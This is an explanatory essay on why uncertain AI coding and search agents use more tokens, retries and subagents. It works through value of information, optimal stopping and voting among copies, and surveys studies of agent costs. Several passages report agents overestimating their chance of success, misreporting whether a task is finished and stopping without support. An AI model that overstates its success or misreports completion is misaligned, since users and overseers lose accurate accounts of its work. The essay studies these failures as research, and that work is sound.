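# Why uncertain AI agents create more agents and use more resources

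## What can an agent spend, and what can it be unsure about?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. Companies sell agents that write software, search the web and do office work. Some agents use more resources when a task goes badly, by searching again, retrying, rereading files or starting further agents to do part of the work. Uncertainty is a likely cause, but few studies measure it directly, and some agents stop too early instead.

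Suppose a shop's invoices sometimes carry yesterday's date, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent searches the code for "invoice date", reads three files and runs the tests, which all pass. It searches again with different words and reopens two of the files. Then it starts two more agents, one to review the time-zone code and one to review last month's changes, and waits for their reports.

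The model in this story only produces text. The program around it, the harness, runs the model in a loop, supplies the tools and can enforce limits. When the model writes a tool call (a request to outside software, such as a search, a file read or a command), the harness carries it out and appends the result to the text that the model reads next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where it repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. A run is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the final answer or stop. The two helpers are subagents, and the agent that started them is their parent agent. Starting a subagent can be another tool call. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found delegation of this kind emerging as a tool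 in its own right.

### Why long runs cost so much

Models read and write text in units called tokens, and providers charge by the token. In the simplest harness, the model gets the whole history again each time it runs: the instruction, every earlier tool call and every result. Call one pass through the loop a turn, and suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The first turn processes 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the total over $n$ turns is

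$$2{,}000 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

That comes to 110,000 tokens for 10 turns and 1.64 million for 40, so four times as many turns use about fifteen times as many tokens. Fan and colleagues, whose measurements Rombaut summarises, call the growing history a "token snowball".

An extra look at a file uses more tokens the earlier it happens, because the model processes the file's text again on every later turn. If the agent opens a 6,000-token file on turn 10 of a 40-turn run, the model processes that text on each of the 30 remaining turns, for a total of 180,000 tokens.

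Providers reduce the price of re-reading with prompt caching, which stores the work already done on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. The number of tokens re-read stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* price list charges $10 per million tokens of ordinary input, $12.50 to write to the cache and $1 to read from it. At these prices, the input for the 40-turn run costs $16.40 without caching and $2.56 with it, of which $1.00 is for writing 80,000 new tokens and $1.56 is for reading 1.56 million old ones. Even at a tenth of the price, re-reading costs more than writing the new tokens, and re-read input also dominates the measured cost of coding agents. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page lists a steeper discount for Claude Fable 5.2, with cache reads at a fortieth of the price of ordinary input, which cuts the input cost of the same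 run from $13.12 to $1.11.

Bolin writes that cache hits make sampling the model linear rather than quadratic in the length of the conversation. This applies to computation, but the bill still grows faster than the conversation because the provider charges for every cached token on every turn. With caching, 10 turns on GPT-6 Astra cost $0.34 in input, and 40 turns cost seven and a half times that. OpenAI also doubles the input and cache rates for any request above 272,000 input tokens.

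Caches are also easy to lose. Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes from the start of the last request that used it, so a parent agent that waits longer than that for its subagents pays to write its whole history to the cache again. Codex once caused cache misses by listing its tools in an inconsistent order. Compaction does reduce the amount re-read, because the harness replaces a long history with a short substitute and later requests build on that.

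Subagents can reduce token use because each starts with its own short history. Two subagents that take 20 turns each process 840,000 tokens between them, about half of what a single agent processes in 40 turns. The saving shrinks or disappears if both read the same files or the parent repeats their work. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how many resources a run used.

### Four things to be unsure about

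An agent is "unsure" of something here when the probability that it has that thing right is well below one. The word implies nothing about feelings. The agent with the invoice bug might be unsure of any of four things.

An agent fixing a wrong date on an invoice may be unsure of the answer, which here is the line of code that produces the date. More searching can settle that. It may also be unsure whether the user wants the invoice to show the date where the shop is or where the customer is. If only the developer knows, more reading won't help. The agent may be unsure whether the task can be done at all, since the fault could be on a payment company's server that it can't access. After it changes a time-zone setting, it may be unsure whether the task is done, because the tests pass but also passed before the change.

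Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of 120 papers, start from an older, coarser technical division between *epistemic* uncertainty, which is missing knowledge, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is noise or ambiguity in the task itself. They point out that the two call for different actions. When knowledge is missing, the agent should retrieve it or hand over to someone else, and when the task is noisy or ambiguous, it should ask for clarification. A single confidence score doesn't show which action is needed. An agent that responds to every kind of doubt with another search will sometimes look for information that doesn't exist.

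### How researchers measure doubt

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Its usefulness depends on calibration, the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model completes 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Coding agents are poorly calibrated. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared agents' estimates, made before, during and after the work, with true success rates of 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three overestimated their success. In the paper's opening example, the estimate is 72% before any code exists and 78% midway through the work.

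Calibration alone would not show which tasks deserve more effort, because a model could answer "35%" to every task and still be perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues tested stated confidence on runs of up to 50 steps and found that it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Multiplying the confidence of each step also doesn't reliably give the confidence of the whole run. In their counterexample, two steps both succeed if the same coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step has a one-half chance of success, so the product is one quarter, but the run's true chance of success is one half.

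A second method runs the model several times and checks whether the results agree. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared the main families of uncertainty measures on five models and four tool-use datasets. Agreement between repeated runs was often the strongest measure, while self-assessment was the best low-compute option in most settings. Ten samples use roughly ten times as much compute as one, so measuring uncertainty this way adds to the agent's resource use. Agreement is also harder to define for actions than for answers, because two different database queries may return the same result. It can also be misleading, since a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

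The third method uses signals from inside the network, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens and the outputs of probes, which are small classifiers trained on the network's internal activations. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) in a crafting game and a simulated web shop. The probes could predict eventual failure from the first round of interaction, when classifiers that used only the agent's outward behaviour did barely better than chance.

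A high score in such results may only show that the predictor can tell hard tasks from easy ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks, each attempted ten times by the same agent. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and assigns each task its failure rate scores 0.90 on AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one (0.5 is guessing). Within either task, the same predictor scores exactly 0.5.

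Across large collections of repeated runs, researchers found that early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on comparisons between attempts at the same task. Ruan and colleagues did keep training tasks separate from test tasks, which stops a probe from memorising a task but not from recognising a hard one. So these signals are probably better indicators of whether the agent can do the task than of whether a particular attempt has gone wrong.

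In the fourth method, the experimenter creates uncertainty by removing information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve and put three to five gaps into each, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions. The agents could ask a simulated colleague who knew the answers. With full information and three attempts per task, GPT-5.4 solved 67.3% of the programming tasks. It solved 1.3% when it had to notice the gaps and ask about them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90.7% to 39.3%.

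Of the four methods, this one gives the clearest evidence about causes, because the experimenter knows what is missing. But it guarantees only that the agent should be unsure. A model can still fill the gap with a confident guess.

An agent sometimes has to explore before it can tell what to ask. On the same benchmark's database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

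Newer models do better when someone tells them to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents incomplete requests based on real freelance jobs and explicitly instructs them to clarify the important details before building anything. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and 67% of its programs passed every test. This tests whether agents can ask well when told to, which is easier than noticing on their own that they should ask.

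Doubt about whether the task is already done needs a different check, which compares the agent's closing report with the actual state of the world. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents in simulated houses, where an agent might switch on the right lamp and then carry on walking around. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, brought about the required state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 was much better at recognising that it had finished. It correctly reported success in 37.1% of all episodes, compared with 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B.

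Agents also commonly make the opposite error and stop too early. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents from unfinished work that they could still have completed, and an ordinary controller stopped without support for doing so in 40 of 66 runs. These studies record only behaviour at the end of a run, so they do not show what probability, if any, the model assigned to being finished.

### Responses, and when they are too much

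An agent in doubt can use more resources, ask the user, answer with a caveat, or stop. The last three end the loop, at least for the moment; Bolin notes that a turn in Codex can end with a question for the user. Asking can also count against an agent in Trinh and colleagues' scoring, which measures the precision of its questions as well as the gaps it resolves. An agent that resolves four out of five gaps by asking fifty questions scores 14.5%.

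*Escalation* is a rise in an agent's use of tokens, tool calls or subagents, either during a run or compared with similar runs, whether or not the rise is worth its cost. *Over-use* is spending whose expected benefit is smaller than its cost. The agent with the invoice bug escalated when it started two subagents. Whether it over-used depends on their cost and expected benefit, which the example doesn't include. If the subagents cost $2 and were expected to raise the chance of a fix by ten percentage points, they were worth starting for any bug that costs the shop more than $20. This is true even if they found nothing, because over-use is judged by the benefit that could be expected beforehand.

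Limits on spending also come in two kinds. A *stated budget* is a limit the model is told about and expected to keep by itself, such as an instruction to make at most 20 tool calls. An *enforced limit* is one at which the harness or provider stops the run, whatever the model decides. The same limit can be both if the instructions state it and the harness enforces it.

Some technical caps don't limit how much a run can use in total. OpenAI cuts off a single GPT-6 Astra response at 128,000 tokens and restricts how many tokens a customer may use per minute, but a harness can keep sending requests within those caps for as long as someone pays. The simulated houses enforced a limit of 5 to 40 steps per run, depending on the task. An agent that reached the limit without filing a report failed the episode, even if the lamp was already on.

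## When is uncertainty a good reason to spend more?

To judge whether an agent uses too many resources, we need to estimate the expected benefit of its next step. A search can help only if its result could change what the agent does, and it is worth running only if the expected improvement outweighs the resources it uses. This expected improvement is usually called the *value of information*, a concept that *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) credits to Howard (1966).

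### The value of information

Write $U(a)$ for the payoff of an action $a$, and $x$ for the result that a search might return. The value of the search is

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid x]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The first term is the agent's average payoff if it sees the result and then picks the best action. The second is its expected payoff from the best action available now.

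Suppose the agent with the invoice bug thinks there is a 70% chance that the cause is a time-zone setting and a 30% chance that it is a change made last month. The agent can make only one repair, and the right one is worth $20. If it repairs the time-zone setting now, the expected value is $14. A search that always identified the cause would raise the expected value to $20, a gain of $6, so no search is worth more than $6.

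A search that points to the right cause 80% of the time is worth $2, because the agent would follow the result either way and expect $16. A search that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent would choose the time-zone repair whatever the result. Even if the search pointed to last month's change, the agent's confidence in the time-zone explanation would fall only from 70% to 61%.

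The less sure an agent is, the more a search can be worth. Perfect information is worth $1 to an agent that is 95% sure and $10 to one that is 50% sure. But this only matters if the search can find the missing fact, and searching the code won't turn up something only the developer knows.

Asking the developer a question also takes the developer's time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh a question's expected gain against that time, instead of asking whenever confidence fell below a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold doesn't account for the stakes, so it treats a doubtful guess in a game like a doubtful diagnosis. Weighing gain against time matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping.

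Acting can also produce information. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the value of acting immediately includes the expected gain from the user's correction, minus the burden that making it places on the user. If the developer will review the repair anyway and can easily undo it, the agent may find out what the developer wants better by making a first attempt than by asking.

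### When to stop searching

An agent can usually search more than once, so it needs a rule for when to stop. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives one for choosing between two hypotheses. The tester updates the odds after each observation and stops as soon as they cross an upper or lower threshold, so the number of observations isn't fixed in advance.

Suppose the agent has made its repair and checks it with an unreliable test, which passes two times in three if the bug is gone and one time in three if it isn't. Each pass doubles the odds that the repair worked, and each failure halves them. If the agent starts at even odds and stops at four to one in either direction, it is right 80% of the time and runs the test 3.6 times on average. An agent that always ran the test five times and went with the majority would be right 79% of the time. *Optimum Character of the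 Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proves more generally that no other method with error rates as low as those of this stopping rule needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

Some runs are much longer than the average. About one time in 58, the agent in this example is back at even odds after running the test ten times, and it should still continue. A long run is therefore weak evidence of overuse.

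The calculation assumes that every observation is new evidence. Rereading the same file doesn't double the odds again, and an agent that counts the file twice will stop with more confidence than the evidence supports.

Wald's rule covers one kind of observation. An agent usually has several things it could try, at different prices. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a row of closed boxes with independent, unknown rewards. Opening a box costs money, and the searcher keeps only the best reward found. Each box gets a *reservation price*, which is the reward in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between opening the box and stopping. Without delays or interest, the reservation price $z$ of a box with cost $c$ and reward $x$ solves

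$$c = \mathbb{E}[\max(x - z,\, 0)]$$

The best strategy is to open boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and to stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

This can put a long shot first. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Without the delays in Weitzman's version, alpha is worth 62.5 on its own and omega 28. But omega's reservation price is 140 and alpha's is 70, so omega goes first. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha, because the company can skip alpha if omega succeeds and still develop it if omega fails. So an agent that moves on to a second attempt after its first fails may be following the best possible plan.

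When every box holds the same prize, the searcher should start with the highest chance of success per dollar. Say three independent approaches might fix the invoice bug, and a fix is worth $20:

| Approach | Chance of success | Cost | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the time-zone setting | 30% | $0.50 | $1.67 |
| Rewrite the date function | 50% | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Start a subagent to audit the billing system | 10% | $3.00 | $30.00 |

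The agent should try the setting, then the date function, and then give up. The audit costs $3 and is worth $2 in expectation, so running it would lose $1 on average, just as it would have before the first two attempts failed. An agent that starts the audit because the cheaper attempts failed is over-using resources.

Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. If the rewards are correlated, opening one box changes what the searcher should expect from the others, and the best strategy can become very complicated. For example, two failed repairs might mean that the fault is on the payment company's server, which would make every remaining approach less promising than it looked.

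The rule also leaves out parallel search. Trying the first two approaches in order costs $1.90 on average, because the agent skips the second if the first works. Trying both at the same time costs $2.50, and the only benefit of the extra 60 cents is speed.

Finally, Weitzman's searcher sees what is in a box after opening it, but an agent whose tests passed both before and after a repair doesn't know whether the repair worked.

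### Computation as a costly choice

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied Wald and Weitzman's reasoning about outside evidence to a machine's own computation. A game-playing program looks ahead through possible moves, and they treated each step of that search like an action in the world, weighing its benefit against the computation it required. Their program for the board game Othello chose the search steps with the highest estimated value. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way.

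Russell and Wefald defined the *value of computation*. *Learning to select computations* (2017) formalizes it as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computation involved. When no available computation has positive value, the machine should stop thinking and act. The same test applies when an agent built on a language model could reason for longer, reread a file or create a subagent.

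Working out the best way to continue can be harder than the original problem, so Russell and Wefald's program valued each computation as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption fails in general. According to Hay and colleagues, programs that use this shortcut tend to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation.

For example, suppose each search for the cause of the invoice bug is right 70% of the time. A single search is worth nothing, because a result pointing to last month's change would only make the two explanations equally likely. But if two independent searches both point there, fixing that change becomes the better choice. Running two searches therefore raises the chance of choosing the right repair from 70% to 78.4%, which is worth $1.68. If each search costs ten cents, an agent that looks only one step ahead will refuse the first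 search and miss this gain.

Hay and colleagues proved that the shortcut can't err in the other direction: whenever it favours another computation, the best policy does too. They also proved an upper limit on how much computation is worth doing. If each step costs $c$ and $N$ is the number of steps that the best policy takes, then

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{\text{value of perfect information}}{c}$$

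For the invoice bug, perfect information is worth $6, so at 50 cents a search the agent should make at most 12 searches on average, however informative they are. An agent that averages 40 searches on problems like this one is searching too much, though a single run of 40 would be only weak evidence of that. The proof assumes a fixed price per step, but an agent's later steps cost more and are harder to justify.

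### Three agents instead of one

An unsure agent can also start copies of itself and take a vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers, three copies work on it with the same information, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

and the gain over a single copy is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$. This is the simplest case of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.

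| Each copy is right | The majority is right | Gain | Value if a right answer is worth $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.352 | −0.048 | −$0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | $0 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | +0.048 | $0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.844 | +0.094 | $1.88 |
| 0.79 | 0.886 | +0.096 | $1.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | +0.072 | $1.44 |

The gain from voting peaks when each copy is right about 79% of the time. It shrinks towards zero as the copies' accuracy approaches 100%, because few errors are left to fix, and as it approaches 50%, because the copies are only guessing. Perfect information would help an agent most at 50%, but its copies' votes don't help there. Below 50%, voting makes the answer worse. So an agent that starts more copies the less sure it is will start most of them when they help least.

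A second copy alone doesn't improve accuracy either, since it can only agree with the first or produce a tie. If the parent agent starts a third copy only when the first two disagree, it gets the same accuracy as always running three but uses only 2.48 copies on average when each is right 60% of the time.

These figures are optimistic, because copies of one model have the same weaknesses. Suppose that half the time all three give the same answer for a shared reason, good or bad, and otherwise answer independently. With copies that are each right 75% of the time, the gain from voting falls from 0.094 to 0.047. The parent would also be too confident when the copies agree. If the copies were independent, a unanimous answer would be right 96% of the time, but here it is right only 82%.

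Voting can lower accuracy even when a model is right more than half the time on average. A model that is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 30% of the time on the other half averages 60%. Voting lowers that to 59.4%, although the table suggests a rise to 64.8%, because the vote hurts on the hard questions more than it helps on the easy ones.

This result doesn't apply to a subagent with new information. Suppose the subagent can read the payment company's logs and is right 80% of the time. A parent that was 60% sure should adopt the subagent's answer, which raises its chance of being right by 0.20. That gain is worth $4, or about four times as much as two more copies would add. A parent that was 50% sure gains 0.30, so in this case the benefit does grow with doubt.

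A reliable check has a similar effect. If a test can recognise a correct repair, the agent needs only one of its attempts to succeed, rather than a majority. With three independent attempts that each have a 40% chance of success, the chance of at least one correct repair is 78.4%, compared with 35.2% for a correct majority.

Subagents can also be worth starting when the work divides into separate parts. If one reviews the time-zone code and another reviews last month's changes, they are answering different questions, so the parent can't put their answers to a vote. Splitting the work this way saves time and usually reduces re-reading, but it doesn't make either review more accurate. If the parent needs both reviews to be right, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that both are is only 81%.

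### Stopping rules for language-model agents

Several recent papers use the classical rules to control agents. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats repeated answers from one model as identical Weitzman boxes, so the harness keeps sampling until an answer's score reaches a cutoff. The right cutoff depends on the price of a sample and on the distribution of scores, which the harness doesn't know at the start. No stopping rule can come within a fixed distance of the best one for every possible distribution. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) extends the approach to choosing which of several models to query next, when their costs and answer quality are also unknown.

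Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, address an earlier choice, which is how many tools to give an agent before it starts. Many harnesses rank tools by relevance, but a ranking doesn't show where to stop. Under the paper's one-step rule, the harness should add the next tool only if

$$\frac{\text{expected added task value}}{\text{cost of the tool}} \ge \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of cost, measured in task value. Suppose one tool adds 0.6 at a cost of 3 and another adds 0.3 at a cost of 1, with values that simply add up. At $\lambda = 0.25$, only the second is worth having. No cutoff on relevance alone can produce that choice, because any cutoff low enough to admit the second tool also admits the first.

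The harness can't decide whether to add another tool based only on whether the agent already has enough, even if that is known exactly. It also needs the probability that the next tool would complete the set.

Feng and colleagues trained a small classifier on past tasks, using the difference in payoff between stopping and the best way of continuing. On 67 retail customer-service tasks with equal tool costs, its average payoff was 0.400. The average was 0.300 for the best fixed number of tools, 0.376 for a simple relevance threshold, and 0.513 for a rule given the required tools in advance. Most of the classifier's improvement over a fixed number therefore came from adapting the number of tools to the task, which the simple threshold also did. The classifier's advantages were clearest when costs were high or varied between tools.

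In live runs, the method gave agents an average of 4.4 of the seven information-reading tools. These agents succeeded on 67% of tasks, compared with 58% for agents with all seven, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. The harness fixes the set of tools before any of them returns a result, so the method can't stop an agent that keeps searching with the tools it has.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether a model can apply a stopping rule by itself. They hid a prize in one of three boxes and let the small model Qwen3-8B either check a box, which multiplied the final reward by a discount factor, or commit to one. The best policy is to commit once the chance of being right exceeds the discount factor, and otherwise to check the box most likely to hold the prize. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, had already shown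 that the option of taking a box unopened can change both the order of search and the point at which to stop. An agent uses this option when it submits an unchecked answer.

When the prompt gave the odds for each box, the model followed the best policy in 94% of games, compared with 23% when it didn't. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody can follow the policy reliably without knowing the odds, but it shows that a small model can do the reasoning once it has them. With its thinking mode off, the model followed the policy in only 20% of games, even when it had the odds.

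Outside such games, the agent has to find the numbers itself. Ding and colleagues also let the model answer factual questions either from memory or after looking up a source, where a look-up multiplied the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma$. Looking up is worthwhile when

$$\gamma \cdot p_{\text{after}} \ge p_{\text{now}}$$

To decide well when to stop, an agent must estimate the chance that its current answer is right, the gain from one more step, and the resources that step would use.

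The model's stated confidence that it was right differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average, and with thinking off it looked up 97.7% of the questions. A correction fitted to other questions reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to about 3 points.

The experiment used the same estimate of the chance of being right after a look-up for every question, although a source helps far more with some questions than with others. Giving the model both estimates raised its average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

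The cost was easy to account for because the prompt stated it. In real work, an agent has to predict how many tokens a step will add, how often it will re-read them and how long the user will wait. If the agent isn't penalized for the tokens or the wait, any step with an expected gain above zero passes the test.

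## Do agents spend more on work they are unsure about?

Coding agents use more tokens on tasks they fail than on tasks they solve, and more when the task description leaves information out. Search agents use more when their search results get worse. These findings are consistent with the idea that uncertainty makes agents use more tokens, but they are only indirect evidence because task difficulty, missing information and poor search results are proxies for uncertainty. The few researchers who measured both an agent's confidence and what it did next found a much less consistent link between the two.

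### What coding agents spend on hard tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 tasks, for a total of 16,000 runs. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, with tests that check each repair. All eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, used the same harness, OpenHands. Their makers have since released stronger models.

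In the most extreme case, one run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same model on the same task. On average across the 4,000 pairs of a model and a task, the run that used the most tokens out of four used only about twice as many as the run that used the fewest.

Ordinary random variation probably doesn't fully explain a thirty-fold gap, however. If it produced the typical ratio of 2, a ratio of 30 would almost never turn up in 4,000 tries. Some runs must have been qualitatively different, perhaps because the agent gave up almost at once or kept repeating the same steps. The spread between runs was also largest on the tasks that used the most resources.

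Runs that cost more were only slightly more accurate. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost, and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. Task difficulty can't explain this pattern, because the comparison is between runs of the same model on the same task.

The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. Even on tasks that every model solved, around half of the file actions by the models that used the most resources, such as Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder, were repeats. Some of these repeats may come from doubt, but an agent also reopens a file to check an edit or because a test has just failed, so repeats are weak evidence about its confidence.

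Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones when the comparison spans different tasks. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that they were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found the same pattern for every agent it examined on SWE-bench Verified, with gaps of 14% to 112%. But when it compared runs on the same task, successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks.

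The reversal can happen because hard tasks take longer whatever the outcome, and agents fail them more often. An agent's failed and successful runs could be equally long at each level of difficulty, and its failed runs would still be longer on average. The comparison within tasks also has a weakness, because different agents attempted each task and the better ones may test more. Still, the raw difference in length between failed and successful runs is weak evidence of how an agent responds to doubt.

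Bai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using the 230 tasks that all eight models solved and the 100 that all eight failed. The models generally used more tokens on the failed tasks, but the increase varied widely. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than 0.5 million more tokens per task, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Since the tasks were the same for every model, the difference must come from how the models work.

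Bai and colleagues think models probably have no reliable way to detect that a task is unsolvable, so they keep exploring and retrying. If so, the models use more tokens because they detect failure late, rather than because they are unsure. Part of Kimi-K2's larger increase may instead come from its high token use in general, which adds up over longer tasks. Across all tasks, it used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5.

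Human ratings of difficulty predict token use poorly. Professional developers had estimated how long each task would take a person, and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between those estimates and token use was 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. The developers' ratings are evidently a rough guide to which tasks are hard for a model, so a study that used them in place of the agent's own uncertainty would miss much of that uncertainty.

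### Agents cannot forecast their own spending

An agent needs to know how many tokens another step will use to decide whether that step is worth taking. Bai and colleagues tested whether agents can predict their token use by letting each one inspect the code and run the existing tests, then asking it to forecast the tokens a full repair would take. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, so the forecasts accounted for at most about 15% of the variation between tasks. All the models tended to guess too low, especially for input tokens, which accumulate as the agent re-reads its history.

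Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting a task's cost as on doing the task. Sonnet 4.5 produced the best forecasts, which cost about a third as much as the task. When the prompt left out a worked example of a forecast, the correlations between forecast and actual cost for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, and the underestimates got worse.

An agent that underestimates how many resources it will use will see too many steps as worthwhile, no matter how accurately it estimates its chance of success. It could then use a lot of resources on hard tasks without reacting to uncertainty in any special way. The underestimate could also be harmless if the agent doesn't consider resource use when choosing its steps.

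Measuring an agent's run predicts its cost better than asking the model for an estimate. *TokenCast* (2026) updates its forecast during the run, using the calls the agent has made and the expected growth of its context, without asking the model anything further. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, made one trial run of a new task for 11 cents and used it to predict the cost of other runs of that task. These predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with actual cost, compared with 0.08 for predictions based only on other tasks.

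### What happens when information is missing

Smékal's experiment mainly examined how the description of a task affects its cost, and it is closer to a causal test than any of the comparisons above. Smékal wrote 12 descriptions of each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ran each description 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. All 2,700 runs used Kimi K3.

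In one of the tasks, a data library silently changes the number type of a coordinate when the user combines dimensions. The full task description has eight parts, including a user story (who needs what, and why), worked examples of correct behaviour, edge cases and formal requirements. The shortest version keeps only a header and the user story, which cuts the length from 600 tokens to 129.

Cutting the description down to the user story raised the cost of a run by 29.7% and the number of turns by 16.4%. The cost estimate is imprecise because there were only five tasks. Its 90% interval runs from 5.1% to 58.7%, and its 95% interval just includes zero, but the cost rose on all five tasks. The median cost and solve rate in the table below pool all the descriptions except the one that revealed the answer.

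| Task | Median cost of a run | Extra cost with only the user story | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn-14053 | $0.11 | 13% | 99.8% |
| astropy-14365 | $0.18 | 16% | 98.0% |
| django-15503 | $1.16 | 21% | 86.3% |
| astropy-13579 | $0.72 | 24% | 99.6% |
| xarray-7393 | $0.46 | 115% | 99.2% |

The last task is the one with the coordinates, and it pulls the pooled figure up. The other four average about 18%.

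Removing information had no measurable effect on whether the agent solved the task. The estimated effect was a fall of 1.9 percentage points (interval −7.4 to +3.6). So the agent seems to have used the extra tokens to work out from the code what had been removed from the description. The runs that reached the turn limit support this. Smékal first stopped runs at 60 turns, which most often cut off those with sparse descriptions, and then repeated the 112 affected runs with a limit of 120. All but four finished successfully.

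This is escalation, but it probably isn't over-use. At the median costs in the table, the bare description added between one cent and about fifty cents to a run. A developer would need several minutes to write out the worked examples and requirements, and that time costs more than the extra agent use.

The content of a description mattered more than its length. Removing any one of the requirements, assumptions, edge cases, key entities or success criteria barely changed the cost, but removing the worked examples raised the number of turns by 7%. The examples state much the same demands as the success criteria, but as concrete cases that must come out right rather than in general terms.

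Concreteness also explains why runs were often cheapest when the agent received only the raw output of the failing tests, as a developer might paste it from a terminal. At low thinking effort, this version was the cheapest of the eleven descriptions on four of the five tasks, although it was longer than the full specification on three of them. Test output shows exactly which case fails and what the result should have been. It also usually names the functions involved, which may save the agent some searching. A well-organised description can cost more than raw test output if it leaves the agent to work out what counts as success.

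(The twelfth version contained the finished repair and told the agent to apply it. That cost 5% to 19% as much as the full description. Smékal left it out of the analysis, since real users rarely know the answer beforehand.)

The description mattered less at higher thinking effort. The most expensive description cost 2.13 times as much as the cheapest at low effort, 1.67 times at high effort and 1.61 times at the maximum. Without the worked examples, the agent took 20.1% more turns at low effort but only 2.1% more at the maximum. Smékal suggests that at low effort the model does extra reasoning only when it has to recover what the description leaves out, so missing information raises the cost. At maximum effort it reasons at length whatever the description contains, so a better description saves little reasoning.

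The effort setting affected cost far more than the missing information did. Raising it from low to maximum multiplied the cost by 3.6 to 6.5, depending on the task. An agent may therefore spend heavily because someone chose a high setting, even if it is no more unsure than usual.

Missing information didn't make agents' costs harder to predict, as it should have if it made the agents erratic. The costs of repeated runs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 around their average, and this hardly changed from one description to another. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the least expensive, close to the ratio of 2 that Bai and colleagues found with other models.

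### Search agents with bad evidence

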